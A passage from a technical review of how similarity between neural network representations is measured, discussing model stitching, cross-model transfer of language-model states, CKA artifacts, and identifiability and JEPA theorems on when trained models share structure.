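Stitching avoids some weaknesses of geometric scores. CKA can stay near 1 after a representation has lost directions that matter, and a few outliers can push it towards zero. The accuracy of a stitched network depends only on what B's later layers respond to. A stitch can also undo a mere change of coordinates. In the four-word example, if cat swaps places with car and dog with lorry, a stitch can reverse the sign of every coordinate so that the later layer labels the words correctly again.

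Balogh and Jelasity (2024) recount in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that studies from 2021 found that networks that had learned the same task under different settings lost very little accuracy when stitched together. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reported that large vision models can be stitched reliably even when their training data and objectives differ, if the stitch is trained suitably.

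Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found the first sign that successful stitching may not mean two layers hold the same information. They trained 16 small image networks and stitched every layer of each into every layer of the others. A layer stitched well into almost every receiver layer at an earlier relative depth, even when the two were far apart. They had expected each layer to match only one or two counterparts. Stitches between trained and untrained networks mostly failed, so the stitch wasn't solving the task by itself.

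Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The networks might preserve fine detail for longer than people assume, or the stitch might "hack" the receiver by giving it representations that are unlike any it normally produces but still lead to the right label. Their measurements didn't settle the question.

### Stitching colours, photographs and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks they knew had learned different things. They gave each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its own background colour, so that either shape or colour alone could identify it. They trained one network on images where only the shape predicted the label and another on images where only the colour did. On images where both did, the colour network stitched into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the stitched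 network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, which contain no digits, and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They used only the colour patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched network assigned the colours to the right digit classes 100% of the time, compared with the digit network's score of 99.0% on its own digits.

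They then replaced the sending network's representations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. These also stitched successfully into a digit network. The next tests used larger networks and photographs from ImageNet. "Stylized" ImageNet alters the photographs so that texture no longer predicts the class. The birdsong network sorts recordings of ten bird species, and this test paired each species with a class of photographs.

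| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final classifier | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Photographs into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

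Random noise scored higher than the ImageNet network does on real photographs. The only pair that failed at every layer was the Stylized network feeding into the ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues attribute this failure to the Stylized network's weaker performance on its own task.

### Why clusters are enough

A little algebra explains the results in the last columns. Suppose the sender puts every input of class k at a point $a_k$, and the receiver's remaining layers assign class k to anything near a point $b_k$. The stitch needs a matrix M and a vector c such that

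$$M a_k + c = b_k \quad \text{for every class } k$$

This has a solution for any choice of the points $b_k$, as long as the K points $a_k$ span K−1 dimensions. Ten random vectors in 64 dimensions practically always do. The stitch can therefore send each of the sender's clusters to the class given by the labels, regardless of where the clusters are or what the inputs in them have in common. If the points in a cluster vary a little, the stitch still works as long as they land on the right side of the receiver's boundaries.

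Two further experiments support this explanation. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues increased the noise around the ten random vectors enough that the clusters began to overlap. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This stitching worked, particularly in the later layers, even though the network represents a 7 and an 8 differently.

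In earlier layers of an image network, the stitch has to apply the same map at every position, so the algebra doesn't carry over directly. Noise failed at the first two points of the ImageNet network, though training the stitch for longer might have helped. Classifiers that have undergone neural collapse have the tight clusters that the argument needs, so any two with the same classes should stitch well in their last layers, whatever image features they rely on.

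In the noise experiments, the noise still carried information, because each sample's cluster revealed its class. The result shows that a stitch needs nothing more. The experiment with colour and shape matters more for ordinary uses of stitching, because it followed the usual procedure. The two networks would disagree about a 3 shown on the background colour of a 7, but the stitching test did not reveal this.

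### Matching representations instead of labels

One possible fix is to stop training the stitch on labels. Balogh and Jelasity compare two ways of fitting T. Write $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ for the two networks' representations of an input x, $h_B$ for the rest of network B, and y for the correct label. Task loss matching, the usual method, minimises the error in the final label. Direct matching minimises the distance to the representation that B itself would have produced:

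$$\text{task loss:}\;\; \min_T \; \text{average of } \mathcal{L}\big(h_B(T(A(x))),\, y\big) \qquad\quad \text{direct:}\;\; \min_T \; \text{average of } \lVert T(A(x)) - B(x)\rVert$$

They tested whether both methods rated each layer of a network as more similar to itself than to any other layer in that network, as any measure of similarity should. They also tested whether each layer's best match in a second network, trained from a different random start, was the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each method got this right for two kinds of image network, a ResNet with 8 blocks and a vision transformer with 12.

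| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task loss matching, a transformer layer usually appeared more similar to some other layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the representations that layer normally receives from unusual ones. In most cases the detector could tell stitched representations from genuine ones, often perfectly. This happened even for some stitches from a layer to itself, even though they had started training as the identity map and needed no change. This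 strongly supports the hacking explanation. When direct matching gave high similarity, the detector classified its representations as normal.

Direct matching did little better than guessing at pairing layers between transformers. Only CKA and the distance version did much better, and they were right only about a third or a quarter of the time. Balogh and Jelasity still see a use for task loss matching, because if even this permissive method fails to produce a working stitch, that is evidence that the representations are incompatible.

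Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of colour and shape, though. Suppose A sorts images into tight clusters by colour and B does so by shape. If colour and shape always go together in the data, an affine map can take A's clusters exactly onto B's.

### Testing what each network ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a test for this case in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image x, they adjust random noise into a second image x′ that the sender represents almost identically to x. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test it on real images.

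Suppose the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel added to every photograph of a cat. An artificial image may then contain the right pixel and little else. The sender treats it as a cat, but a receiver that relies on ears and fur doesn't. The receiver's responses to the artificial images have little to do with its responses to real cats, so the stitch learns a map that fails on real photographs. If both networks ignore the same differences between images, the stitch should learn much the same map as it would from the real images.

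The researchers stitched four senders into one receiver that classifies small photographs. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a network that had first learned without labels, and a network trained on images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four, including with direct matching. In the new test, similarity for the pixel network quickly fell to chance. The decline was steeper the more a sender's training differed from the receiver's.

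Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they can check their results only against intuition. Their test may also be too strict. Pairs of networks trained to resist small malicious changes to images consistently scored higher than ordinary pairs, and earlier work had found that ordinary networks each develop their own responses to unnatural inputs. Two networks could therefore score low because they respond differently to unnatural images that neither will ever be given, even if they respond to photographs in the same way.

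### The same information about what?

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) ask what a successful stitch does prove. Their answer uses usable information, the amount by which a representation improves predictions of some target Y when the predictor has to come from a limited family, such as linear maps. Information that only a more complicated predictor could extract doesn't count.

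They prove that stitching measures a quantity of this kind. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be the two representations and S the set of stitches allowed. Then

$$\text{usable information in } Z_B \text{ beyond } Z_A = \max\Big(0,\; \min_{s\in S}\,\text{loss}\big(h_B(s(Z_A))\big) - \text{loss}\big(h_B(Z_B)\big)\Big)$$

where the loss measures how badly the network predicts Y. If the result is zero, A's representation supplies everything about Y that B's later layers get from B's own.

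The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of Y. Suppose we stitch between model A from the four-word example and model D, which puts cat and dog at one point and car and lorry at another. If Y is "animal or vehicle", stitches work perfectly in both directions. If Y is the word itself, a stitch from D into A gets only half the words right, because D doesn't distinguish cat from dog or car from lorry. A stitch from A into D still matches D's own accuracy, which is also one half. A single stitch therefore can't establish that two models hold the same information, even about one target.

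Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. They also measured how similar the same representations were on photographs with 100 narrow classes grouped into 20 broad ones. Similarity on the broad classes was at least as high as on the narrow ones, with rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training. Showing that two models hold the same information about everything would require using the input itself as Y and testing whether each representation can reconstruct the other. Models that pass this test are similar on every task whose answer depends on the input, but models can be similar on a particular task without passing it.

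On this account, nothing is wrong with the result for the colour and shape networks. Both representations determine the label, so on those images they hold the same information about it. Athanasiadis and colleagues want a similarity measure to separate the two because the networks rely on different features, so the disagreement is about what "similar" should mean. But both accounts rule out the inference Smith and colleagues attacked, that a successful stitch on a set of labels shows shared information about everything else in the images. The studies behind both accounts are also limited, because nearly all their evidence comes from image classifiers.

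### Moving facts between language models

A recent experiment with language models avoids several of these problems. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether one language model could use another's representation of a subject, such as France, to recall a fact about it. They give the recipient model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". They then replace the recipient's hidden state at "Germany", meaning its representation at that word in one layer, with the donor model's hidden state at "France". The transfer succeeds if the recipient then answers "Paris".

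The two models use different coordinates, so the state needs a map. If $z_A$ is the donor's state and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average states of the two models, the recipient gets

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

where R is a rotation (which may include a reflection) and s is a single number that matches the overall spread. A standard formula gives the R that best aligns the two models' states for the same subjects, so this is a form of direct matching, with no training on the recipient's answers. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall and tested it on facts about other subjects.

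The tests covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. They used 8,800 facts across 16 relations, such as capitals and authors.

| State put into the recipient | Median success | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own state for the new subject | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's state after rotation and scaling | 41% | 34–46% |
| Best control, such as a random or shuffled rotation | not given | 0.6–2.2% |

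Swapping a single state often fails even within one model, so the appropriate ceiling for transfer is the result obtained with the recipient's own state. Transfer ranged from about 60% of that ceiling for one pair of Qwen models to 93% for one pair of Llama models. Chaining two rotations through a third model kept a median 99% of the accuracy of a direct rotation, so the maps are consistent with one another. Rotations restricted to the 256 directions of largest variation in each model kept 74%.

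This design meets the objection about clusters much better than ordinary stitching does. An affine map can send ten clusters to any ten places, but a rotation preserves all distances between points, so it can align two clouds closely only if their geometry already matches. That restriction isn't enough on its own, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has over 8 million adjustable numbers and can match a few thousand nearly perpendicular points in almost any order. Such a match would be useless for new subjects, so the most important evidence that the models share structure is the success on subjects left out of the fitting and the failure of shuffled rotations.

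More flexible maps rarely did better. Ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large weights, did significantly worse than the rotation in 11 of the 20 pairs and better in one. When the researchers rescaled its output, it did worse in three and better in four, which suggests that much of its disadvantage came from shrinking the states. A small neural network trained to do the mapping did worse in 11 pairs and better in one.

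The experiment uses only facts that both models already know, so it can't show how much knowledge they have in common. It also covers only one kind of task, and a state could carry enough information to identify France as the subject of a question while differing from the recipient's own state in most other respects. Excluding the test subjects from the fitting doesn't exclude their answers, and when many subjects in a relation share an answer, a rough match might be enough to produce it.

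All the models tested are transformers that predict the next word, and they were probably trained on much of the same text, which may affect the results. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, by CKA, middle layers agree more when models share an architectural family (those that use only the preceding text, or those that use text in both directions). Family matters more than which company built the models or where the training data came from. Mutual k-NN gave no clear answer on this. It would also help to test a rotation from a donor with random weights, because random and shuffled rotations don't show how much of the match comes from the words in the prompts.

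Cheng and colleagues also found that a rotated donor state recovered 18% of the recipient's "dark memories", facts that it stores but fails to recall. They suggest that recall can fail because the recipient represents the subject poorly, even though it stores the fact. This explanation holds only if the answer comes from the recipient's weights. If the donor's state for France already contains information about Paris, the donor may have supplied part of the answer.

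### Information a model holds but may not use

If putting a new state into a model changes its answer, the model uses something in that state. Much of the research on representations relies on a weaker test called a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the representation, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change or remove the information and see whether the output changes.

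Usama and Chang, whose comparison of trained and untrained language models appeared earlier, argue that much of what language models share can be decoded but is not used. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly. They then applied the probe to a second model, where it was right 66% of the time. When they removed the directions the probe relied on from the models' representations, only 1.5% of answers changed.

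Both numbers are less informative than they look. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe transferred very little information. The 1.5% comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved, which give at most 70 answers, so it represents about one changed answer. In a larger test on problems that at least 10 models solved, 5.5% of answers changed. Removing the same number of random directions would show whether even this effect depends on which directions are removed.

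The probe may also be detecting a signal that the problem is easy, which could predict whether a model will succeed without playing any part in working out the answer. Removing that signal would leave the answer unchanged, even if the models fully used the rest of their shared information. The experiment shows that one weak signal has little effect, but it doesn't show that shared representations in general go unused.

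### Do models agree most when they are wrong?

Usama and Chang claim that models agree more about problems they get wrong. They sorted their 800 problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. If models converge because they are learning an accurate picture of the world, one would expect them to agree more about problems they get right.

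The width effect inflates these scores, because the layers have well over a thousand units and each group has only about 200 problems. The paper reports an average of 0.612 for all 800 problems, but both subsets score far higher. Sample size could produce a difference this large. Under the formula for unrelated data, two tables with an effective dimension of 1,260 would score 0.61 on 800 inputs and about 0.86 on 200. Real models aren't unrelated, and the paper's figures may average over different layers, but we can learn little from the size of these scores.

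The gap between the two groups is harder to dismiss. The groups are similar in size, so for tables of equal effective dimension the formula gives a difference of at most 0.03, less than half the observed 0.067. The overlap in neighbours, which the width effect hardly affects, was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584).

But the mix of problems in each group could explain part of the gap. The problems came from four sources, and if one group contains a more varied mix, models can agree simply by telling the sources apart. The differences within each source look less impressive:

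| Source | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science questions | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The average of these four is only 0.02. Each source has 200 problems, so its hard and easy groups are small and may differ in size, which makes the width effect a bigger problem again. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is the exception because there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed have to work alike. They say this explanation is after the fact and needs its own test.

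The most important comparison is with the untrained networks, which had an average CKA of 0.864 on the full set of problems. This is between the trained models' scores on hard and easy problems. If untrained networks also agree more on the hard problems, the pattern comes from the wording of the problems and has nothing to do with failure. The published comparison doesn't separate the untrained scores by difficulty, so this possibility remains open.

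Usama and Chang also report that agreement between models is high before the models settle on an answer (0.875) and much lower afterwards (0.274), which would mean that they process problems similarly but produce answers differently. The paper places the dividing point at the first layer where a probe predicts correctness better than chance. But it also reports a CKA of 0.917 in deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with such a collapse in agreement late in the network.

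### The same function from almost any representation

The separation these measurements describe is mathematically possible. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for a simple network whose output for an input x is $W_2W_1x$. The hidden representation is $W_1x$, but only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so a wide enough hidden layer allows a huge range of representations for the same function. In one example, the network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden representations formed the outline of an elephant.

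RSA would show little resemblance between the elephant network and one whose hidden layer reflected the hierarchy. A linear stitch could still connect them without loss, because the elephant network's representation contains everything needed to produce the output. Conversely, two networks can share a hidden representation but use it differently because they differ in $W_2$.

When a network's solution has the smallest total squared weights, the training data fully determine the similarities between inputs in its hidden layer. All networks with such a solution therefore have the same similarities, and their hidden representations differ only by a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific, and call those that depend on the particular choice of weights task-agnostic.

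They then asked what might push a network towards the task-specific kind. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs, but resistance to noise in the weights does. The smallest possible network shows why. It has one hidden unit, weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the task of reproducing its input, so any weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ are perfect. Noise η in the input changes the output by $w_1w_2\eta = \eta$, whichever weights we choose. Now add independent noise of variance σ² to each weight instead. For inputs with an average square of 1, the expected squared error is

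$$\sigma^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4$$

With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the first term is 2σ². With $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, it is about 100σ², although both networks compute the same function. The error stays low only when the weights are balanced, and this fixes the size of the hidden representation.

The proofs cover networks with two linear layers, but simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. Since networks can do the same task without representing it alike, high agreement between trained models may be a sign that training favoured solutions with small or noise-resistant weights, in addition to anything it shows about what the models have learned.

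## When does theory guarantee that well-trained models share structure?

Two models can both perform well without agreeing, so a guarantee of agreement needs some further condition. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) noted that guarantees under realistic assumptions were still lacking. Theorists have since proved several results, some positive and some negative.

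### Equal outputs

Language models and classifiers usually end with the same step. The model turns an input x into an embedding f(x), a list of M numbers. It also stores an "unembedding" vector g(y) for each possible label or next word y, and computes probabilities from the inner products of the two:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

We can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix A and undo the change in the unembeddings without affecting the outputs, as with any layer and the weights that follow it. A model is identifiable if its outputs determine its representations up to a known class of changes, such as multiplication by an invertible matrix.

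To see that no other freedom remains, pick a reference label $y_0$ and write $g_0(y)=g(y)-g(y_0)$. Then

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot g_0(y)$$

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the $g_0$ vectors of M chosen labels, and let L′ be the matrix for the same labels in the second model. The log-ratios are equal, so $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$ for every input x. If L is invertible, then f(x) = Af′(x), with the same matrix A for all inputs.

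The theorem therefore needs a diversity condition. There must be M labels whose vectors $g_0(y)$ are linearly independent, and M inputs whose embeddings are also linearly independent after subtracting the embedding of a reference input. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models can easily meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 dimensions cannot meet it, because ten labels give at most nine independent differences $g_0(y)$.

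Collapse breaks the condition. Suppose the unembeddings of a three-dimensional model all have 0 as their third coordinate. The third coordinate of f(x) then has no effect on the outputs, so it could encode background colour in one model and noise in another. If instead the embeddings all have 0 as their third coordinate, the third coordinate of the unembeddings is arbitrary. A classifier in full neural collapse uses only K−1 directions for K classes, so it fails the condition whenever its last layer has more than K−1 dimensions.

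Even when the condition holds, identical outputs don't guarantee a high CKA or mutual k-NN score, because the models' representations may still differ by an invertible linear map. Such a map preserves information but not distances, as with models A and C in the first section, and a strong enough stretch can also change which inputs are neighbours. The theorem also doesn't show that the models have learned the truth. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a representation statistically identifiable if training produces it consistently, and structurally identifiable if it is consistently "correct", meaning that it recovers something about how the data arose.

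### Nearly equal outputs

Two real models never have exactly equal outputs. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the difference between two models' output distributions can be as small as we like while their embeddings remain far from any linear relationship. Their construction reorders the labels, and a small version fits on a circle. In the first model, the unembeddings of labels 1 to 5 sit in order at the corners of a regular pentagon, all with length ρ. Each input has an embedding of length 1 that points at the corner of its correct label. The second model uses the same corners but places the labels in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, so no two labels that were adjacent still are.

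If the labels are equally common, every correlation between a coordinate of the first model's embeddings and one of the second's is exactly zero. Yet both models give the correct label the highest probability for every input, and lengthening the unembeddings raises that probability. At ρ = 6, that probability is 97% in both models, and the KL divergence is 0.21. At ρ = 18, with the same embeddings, the probability is above 99.999% and the divergence is 0.00016. Nielsen and colleagues raised the length from 3 to 18 in their own simulation. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

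The two models differ only in which wrong labels they rate most probable, and they give all the wrong labels low probability. KL divergence weights each difference by the label's probability, so these differences barely affect it. But the proof of the linear relationship uses the log-probabilities of M labels, however improbable they are.

A corollary is that two classifiers can both have almost no training error and still have unrelated embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two embedding dimensions. The truck embeddings lay between those of cars and ships in one run and between those of cars and horses in another. The two runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the runs was about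 1.1, which is not small, and two dimensions leave little room to arrange ten classes.

They also constructed a distance between output distributions for which closeness does carry over to the representations. Its main term compares how each label's log-probability varies across inputs:

$$\max_y \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]}$$

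Here $\psi_p(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$. The distance weights rare and common labels equally, so reordering the pentagon produces a large distance at any ρ. The full version also includes a similar comparison across labels and takes the maximum over all labels except one. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

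The bound is informative only when ε, the distance between the two models' output distributions, is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions. For a model with 1,000 dimensions, that threshold is 0.0005. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. Ordinary training reduces each model's KL divergence to the data, not the distance between the models. There is some evidence that larger networks reduce this distance anyway. On an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, widening the hidden layers from 16 to 256 units brought both the output distributions and the representations of separately trained networks closer together.

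### Encoders that never see each other's data

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a stronger kind of agreement for a different kind of training. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that images and text are different kinds of observations of those states, and that each observation determines its state. Each encoder learns from positive pairs, which are inputs whose representations the training pulls together, and another term in the loss prevents collapse.

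Suppose that positive image pairs and positive text pairs link the same states equally often, and that the training objective has only one best solution apart from rotations. Then perfectly trained image and text encoders agree up to a rotation, even if neither has seen the other's data. This is because pixels and words are two ways of labelling the same states, so both encoders solve the same problem.

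The difficult assumption is that the best solution is unique. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for whitened training, which requires the encoder's k outputs to have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. These are strict versions of what VICReg's penalties encourage, and they exclude both complete and dimensional collapse. For a whitened output h and a positive pair of states z and z′,

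$$\text{average of } \big(h(z)-h(z')\big)^2 = 2-2\,\mathrm{corr}\big(h(z),h(z')\big)$$

The best encoder therefore learns the k uncorrelated patterns that positive pairs preserve best. If the correlations of patterns across positive pairs are ordered $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$, the solution is unique up to rotation if $\mu_k$ is larger than $\mu_{k+1}$, a condition called a spectral gap.

We can check this on the four words from the first section. Suppose 80% of positive pairs show the same thing twice, and the rest match a cat with a dog or a car with a lorry.

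| Pattern | cat | dog | car | lorry | Correlation, 80% same thing | Correlation, always same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car against the rest | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cat and lorry against the rest | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

An encoder with one output has to learn the difference between animals and vehicles, and only the sign can vary. If the encoder has two outputs, there is no unique solution, because the other two patterns are equally good choices for the second output.

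Real observations also contain details that don't come from the state, such as the wording of a caption or the angle of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun call a positive pair a good view if it is two separate observations, such as two captions of one photograph, and a bad view if it is two altered copies of one observation. With bad views, a text encoder may use some of its outputs to represent wording, and no rotation can match those outputs to an image encoder's. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-word prediction has a similar form and argue, less formally, that it behaves like bad-view training because the start of a text and its continuation share an author and a style. The optimum of next-word prediction also determines the embeddings only up to an invertible linear map, as in the softmax theorem.

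### Testing the theorem on captions

Balestriero and LeCun tested the prediction about views by training text encoders on the captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph. They compared the results with DINOv2.

| Training of the text encoder | Neighbours shared with DINOv2 (chance 0.01) | Correct caption ranked first after one rotation | Share of representation explained by the scene | Error after the best rotation (64 if unrelated) |
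|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good views | 0.232 | 24.6% | 0.804 | 33.5 |
| Bad views | 0.132 | 13.3% | 0.655 | 39.4 |
| Next-word prediction | 0.122 | 11.8% | 0.608 | 40.3 |

The order matches the prediction, and the first gap is large. But even with good views, the remaining error is more than half what unrelated representations would give, so the two encoders are far from rotated copies of each other.

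The advantage persisted at a larger scale. A good-view encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images, scored 0.184 on the original Platonic benchmark. Next-word prediction on the same texts scored 0.111, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger, scored 0.154. However, an image-captioning model had written two of the three texts for each image, so some visual knowledge reached the encoder indirectly. In a smaller test, good views scored 0.107 with these captions and 0.060 with a text-only model's paraphrases of the original text.

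They also tested whether a rotation is the right kind of map. They fitted maps from image to text representations on one dataset and used them to write captions for another. On a standard caption score, the rotation reached 0.802 on the new dataset, compared with 0.635 for an unrestricted linear map and 0.585 for a small neural network. The linear map had done slightly better than the rotation on the dataset used for fitting, so the rotation may have done better on the new one partly because it has less freedom to overfit.

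None of these experiments satisfies the theorem's assumptions exactly, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge. A caption doesn't determine the photograph, and DINOv2 learned from crops of single images, which are bad views. The text encoders used the SIGReg penalty instead of whitening, and SIGReg failed to prevent collapse in 3 of 36 runs at the default setting when the size of training steps wasn't limited. An experiment with video came closer by using different frames and different captions of a clip as good views. Image and text encoders shared 6.7% of neighbours when both had good views and 3.9% when neither did.

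### Two objections

The phrase "two observations of one scene" also covers pairs whose members show exactly the same state. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that if every pair is like this, the pairs preserve every pattern perfectly. All the correlations are then 1, as in the last column of the table of patterns, so there is no gap. One encoder could separate animals from vehicles while another separated cats and cars from dogs and lorries. Both would be optimal, but they would have nothing in common. Li calculates that with 60 states and 8 outputs, the best solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, of which rotations of a single solution account for only 28.

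The formal theorem still holds, because it also allows pairs that link different but related states. Those links make two encoders place cats near dogs. But the theorem's uniqueness assumption then needs separate justification, and Li notes that the experiments don't establish that assumption. Something outside the idealised theorem probably helps produce the observed agreement. One possibility is that networks tend to represent similar inputs similarly. Another is that shortened captions of different scenes can be identical, which would link those scenes. The second would fit the finding that using whole captions instead of shortened ones reduced retrieval from 24.6% to 18.5%, although Balestriero and LeCun attribute the drop to details the captions don't share, which shortening removes.

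*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) shows that SIGReg-type penalties, which reward normally distributed outputs, can also undermine the guarantee. When there are only two scenes, an encoder that ignores everything except the scene outputs just two values, which match a normal distribution poorly. An encoder that also uses the wording outputs four values and matches it better. In Xu's example, this improvement outweighs the added loss from separating positive pairs, so every optimal encoder keeps some information about the wording. Swapping two observations of one scene then gives another optimal encoder that isn't a rotation of the first.

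Xu proves a similar result with 512 outputs, a spectral gap and exact whitening in addition to the penalty. The proof shows only that more than 0.015% of the variance comes from irrelevant detail, so the guaranteed effect is very small. The result refutes a general guarantee but doesn't show that real encoders trained this way disagree much.

Discarding detail can also make a model worse. In another of Xu's experiments, the next token depended partly on the detail that good views remove. An encoder that nearly eliminated this detail had a prediction loss of 0.67, compared with 0.39 for one trained on next-token prediction. Good views produce agreement partly by removing distinctions, and whether those distinctions matter depends on the task.

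### Viewpoints and attributes

In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate JEPAs on different views of the same environment and fitted one linear map between them. The map explained 89% of the variance in new examples for toys photographed from directions 160 degrees apart, and 85% for front and rear car cameras.

Zhang and colleagues start their theoretical explanation from a symmetry. If a JEPA predicts perfectly, applying a linear map A to its encoder f and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the prediction perfect. This explains why two models may differ by a linear map, but not why they should differ only by a linear map. To explain that, they assume that neither representation has lost too many directions and that both models learn the same predictive factors, which is already most of the conclusion.

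The explained variance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The map still explained 62% of the variance after the researchers scrambled the pixels, although the share of common neighbours fell from 73% to 14%. The effect is not specific to JEPAs either, since MoCo v3, a contrastive method, reached 99% on the toys. On ImageNet, the paper reports 87% for JEPAs in one comparison and 49% in another.

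Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, aim for a weaker form of agreement, on neighbours instead of whole representations. They divide a representation into signal, bias and noise:

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta$$

The signal Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes an input has, such as "bridge" or "tourist attraction", and it is the same for every model. The bias consists of M(X), the strength each attribute receives, and A, which assigns each attribute a direction. Both differ between models. The noise η is estimation error from limited training data. The conditions are that each input has only k attributes, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and each strength lies between $\phi/\sqrt{k}$ and $\Phi/\sqrt{k}$. Severe dimensional collapse would violate the condition on directions, because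 a few dimensions cannot hold many nearly perpendicular directions.

If two inputs share s attributes, and we ignore the small error terms, their similarity lies between $\phi^2s/k$ and $\Phi^2s/k$. Take k = 10, φ² = 0.5 and Φ² = 1.5. An input that shares two attributes with a given photograph has a similarity to it between 0.1 and 0.3, and one that shares eight has a similarity of at least 0.4. Every model therefore places the input with eight shared attributes closer to the photograph, though models may disagree about how much closer. But an input that shares six attributes can have a similarity anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so models can rank it above or below the one that shares eight. The guarantee covers broad similarity but not the exact list of nearest neighbours, which fits the finding by Koepke and colleagues that vision and language models agree mainly on coarse distinctions.

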